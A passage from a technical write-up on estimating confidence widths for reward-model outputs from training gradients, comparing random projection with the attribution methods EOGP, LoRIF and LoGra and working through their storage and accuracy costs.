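With unrelated gradients and 8,192 dimensions, the new response's confidence width is only slightly larger than a training example's. The ratio between the two widths has fallen from 1.41 to 1.06, and increasing β can't restore it because β multiplies both widths.

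The dual form shows why. The new gradient's inner products with the training gradients should all be zero. After projection, each is off by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, which is small enough to satisfy the lemma. But the squares of all 62,000 errors add up to about 7.6, while the gradient's squared length is only 1. These chance overlaps have the same effect in the formula as training data that covered the new direction. Geometrically, 62,000 vectors pointing in unrelated directions fill a space of 8,192 dimensions, so they leave no direction uncovered.

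With 100 groups of identical gradients, the training data occupy only 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and projection does almost no harm. The harm from projection therefore depends on the effective dimension, which is 31,000 for the unrelated gradients and 100 for the groups.

Real gradients are probably closer to the groups. Hu and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall off quickly in three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. Even so, they needed 10 to 100 times the effective dimension to get close to the best attribution quality. By that standard, 8,192 dimensions would be enough if the effective dimension were no more than about 80 to 800. Nobody seems to have published the effective dimension for a reward model, though a developer could estimate it from the eigenvalues of K for a few thousand pairs.

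Increasing λ lowers the effective dimension, so the projected widths approximate the exact ones better. But the exact widths may be less useful when λ is large, because they depend less on the data. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an intermediate λ was usually best for attribution. They suggest choosing λ first, using a large number of projection dimensions, and then finding the smallest number that works.

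The 62,000 pairs also outnumber the 4,096 final-layer features, so they can cover every direction in that feature space. Projecting the gradients to 8,192 dimensions gives only twice as many features, so a confidence width computed from them could lose much of the expected advantage of using gradients.

### Compression that keeps the unseen directions

The newer attribution methods use the training gradients to choose which directions to keep. EOGP rescales the gradients by an approximate Hessian built from Kronecker factors, then keeps the directions in which the rescaled training gradients are largest. Heo and colleagues prove that this is the best linear compression for attribution under their error measure. On GPT-2, EOGP predicted the effect of retraining better than the other compression methods did with 16 times the storage.

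The same choice can make confidence widths far too small. A direction in which no training example has a gradient adds nothing to any attribution score, so it is safe to drop there, but it contributes the most to a width. In the three-weight network from earlier, every training gradient is (1, 1, 0), and the unfamiliar input (1, 3) has the gradient (1, 1, 3). Keeping only the leading training direction removes the third component of that gradient, and the width at (1, 3) drops from 3.04 to 0.47, the same as at a training point. Good results on attribution benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a compression method is suitable for widths.

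LoRIF, another attribution method, contains a formula that avoids this problem. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, also find the r leading directions vⱼ of the training gradients, with singular values σⱼ, but they keep the λI term for all the other directions. Used for a width, their formula becomes

gᵀZ⁻¹g ≈ (1/λ) · [gᵀg − Σⱼ σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ) · (vⱼᵀg)²].

A direction outside the leading r keeps the full uncertainty it had before any data were seen. Leaving out directions can therefore only make the width too large, which is the safer error for a penalty. In the three-weight network, one direction is enough for the exact answer at both points.

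Li and colleagues apply the formula to gradients already projected layer by layer, and they have used it on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million training examples. In attribution, most of the time goes into loading stored gradients. For 1,000 queries on GPT-2 with 233,000 examples, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of which was loading, and LoRIF took 7 seconds. Computing a confidence width avoids this step because it requires only the vⱼ and σⱼ, not the individual training gradients.

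For LoRA weights, the formula would work even without projection. Each direction vⱼ takes 140 MB, so a hundred take 14 GB, and applying them to a new gradient takes a small fraction of the arithmetic of a forward pass. A hundred directions would be enough if the training gradients are as concentrated as in the grouped example. If they are spread more evenly, the widths for familiar responses would be too large, and the penalty would constrain the policy more than it should.

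To cover all the large weight matrices, one could combine LoGra's projection with the dual form. A 7-billion-parameter model of the kind Heo and colleagues tested has 224 such matrices, and 64 × 64 numbers for each gives 917,504 dimensions, far more than the 62,000 pairs. The stored gradients would take 114 GB and K another 15 GB, which fits on two large GPUs. Each new response would need about 57 billion multiplications on top of the backward pass, under 2% of the work of scoring it. Unlike approximations that handle each layer separately, this one keeps the correlations between layers. However, the table's widths for 917,504 dimensions are somewhat optimistic for this design because they assume an ordinary random projection. Hu and colleagues show that projecting the two factors separately takes more dimensions for the same accuracy, with the number growing as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².
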